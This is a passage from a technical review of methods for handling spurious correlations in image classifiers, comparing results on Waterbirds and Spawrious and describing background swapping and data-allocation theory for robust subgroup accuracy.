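| CLIP, without training on the task | 79.9% | Roder and Schweighofer |

None of the older methods clearly improved on ERM, and IRM was far worse. Group DRO and last-layer retraining can give more weight to exceptions to the spurious correlation only if the data contain some. eX2L gained 11.4 points, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.7.

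On Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues report much larger gains from the same penalties. Worst-group accuracy was 23.7% for ERM and between 84% and 86% for IRM, MMD, CORAL, DANN and group DRO. The ERM score is unusually low, with a standard deviation of 21 points; Roder and Schweighofer obtained 74.9%. ERM was also trained on randomly drawn images, while the other methods drew equally from environments with different group proportions or from the groups themselves. Such sampling can weaken the correlation without any penalty. CORAL's penalty ignores the labels, so the sampling may also explain why CORAL averaged 63.6% on Medina and colleagues' Colored MNIST, compared with 30.0% in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

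Larger pretrained models do not reliably avoid the problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them without further training. CLIP matches images to text descriptions, SAM 3 finds objects named in a prompt, and Qwen3-VL is a language model that also accepts images.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, hard many-to-many, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 79.9% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.0% |
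| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 73.8% |

These models were not trained on the benchmarks' training images, so they could not have learned the correlation from them. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results on Spawrious to pretraining data that contains many dog pictures and no strong link between breed and background. Waterbirds, by contrast, do usually appear near water. But low scores on Waterbirds could also mean that a model cannot identify which species count as waterbirds, and CLIP's overall accuracy was only 60.0%. The evidence for a background effect is clearer for Qwen3-VL, whose performance dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background.

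### Swapping backgrounds

A more direct remedy is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The method of Roder and Schweighofer, AutoBackSwap, does this in three steps:

1. A small detector learns to separate the object from the background. For Waterbirds it trains on 287 images in which someone has marked the squares of a coarse grid that contain the bird.
2. An image generator fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
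3. During training, the method pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background.

The method picks one of the two classes with equal probability and then takes a background from that class, without needing labels for which backgrounds show water. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them, so half of the new backgrounds show water, whichever bird is in front.

Roder and Schweighofer tested this on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. They used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

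| Method | Full training set | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

When exceptions were available, swapping was only slightly better than retraining the last layer. Without them, accuracy fell sharply for every method except those that separate bird and background. An earlier technique by Chang and colleagues, which uses exact outlines of the birds, reached 79.1%. Stronger generic augmentation, which mixed images together and changed their colours, lowered ERM's accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

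The quality of the filled-in backgrounds hardly mattered. Replacing the generated patch with the image's average colour lowered the score by only a few points. Detector errors were more serious if they left parts of the bird behind, presumably because those fragments then appear in pictures with the wrong label. Marking too much of the image as bird had little effect on the score.

Like MaskTune, background swapping works only if the shortcut and the stable feature occupy different parts of the image. Applying it to CelebA would first require deciding which parts of a face indicate gender.

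### Choosing which examples to collect

Where exceptions exist but are expensive to collect, a practitioner has to decide how many are enough. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that equal groups are often unnecessary. They model the stable feature and the shortcut as two normally distributed signals, whose separation between classes they write as m₁ and m₂. A linear classifier gives the shortcut a weight τ relative to the stable feature. If the classes are equally common and the correlation is equally strong in both, its accuracy is

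$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign applies to examples that fit the shortcut and the minus sign to exceptions. The table works this out for m₁ = m₂ = 2, the values in their main analysis, using the τ that maximises accuracy on the training data.

| Training examples that fit the shortcut | Weight τ | Average over groups | Worst group |
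|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 65% | 0.10 | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 84.1% | 70.9% |

Moving from 95% to 65% recovers almost all of the lost average accuracy. The remaining loss is on the exceptions, whose accuracy is still 2.5 points below the balanced level. Pan and colleagues base their theory on average accuracy. In their grid of group proportions, the best tenth all averaged at least 91.8%, but a mix with a nearly optimal average can still leave a noticeable gap for the worst group.

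They also trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, and many unequal mixes matched or exceeded the balanced one. They used the theory to calculate which change in the proportions would raise average accuracy fastest. Making this change improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal groups. However, they chose the three starting mixes for this test because the theory predicted a substantial difference there, so the advantage is probably smaller in a typical case.

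The same calculation can guide resampling. On a version of Waterbirds, repeating rare examples until the groups were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while repeating them to reach the calculated mix gave 54.1%. The comparison for discarding common examples is unreliable because the paper lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, which cannot be higher than the average over groups, listed as 77.7%.

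Unlike background swapping, data allocation needs group labels and at least some examples of every group. But it does not require a shortcut that someone can cut out of a picture. Pan and colleagues also applied it to the text of CivilComments with BERT, a small language model by current standards.
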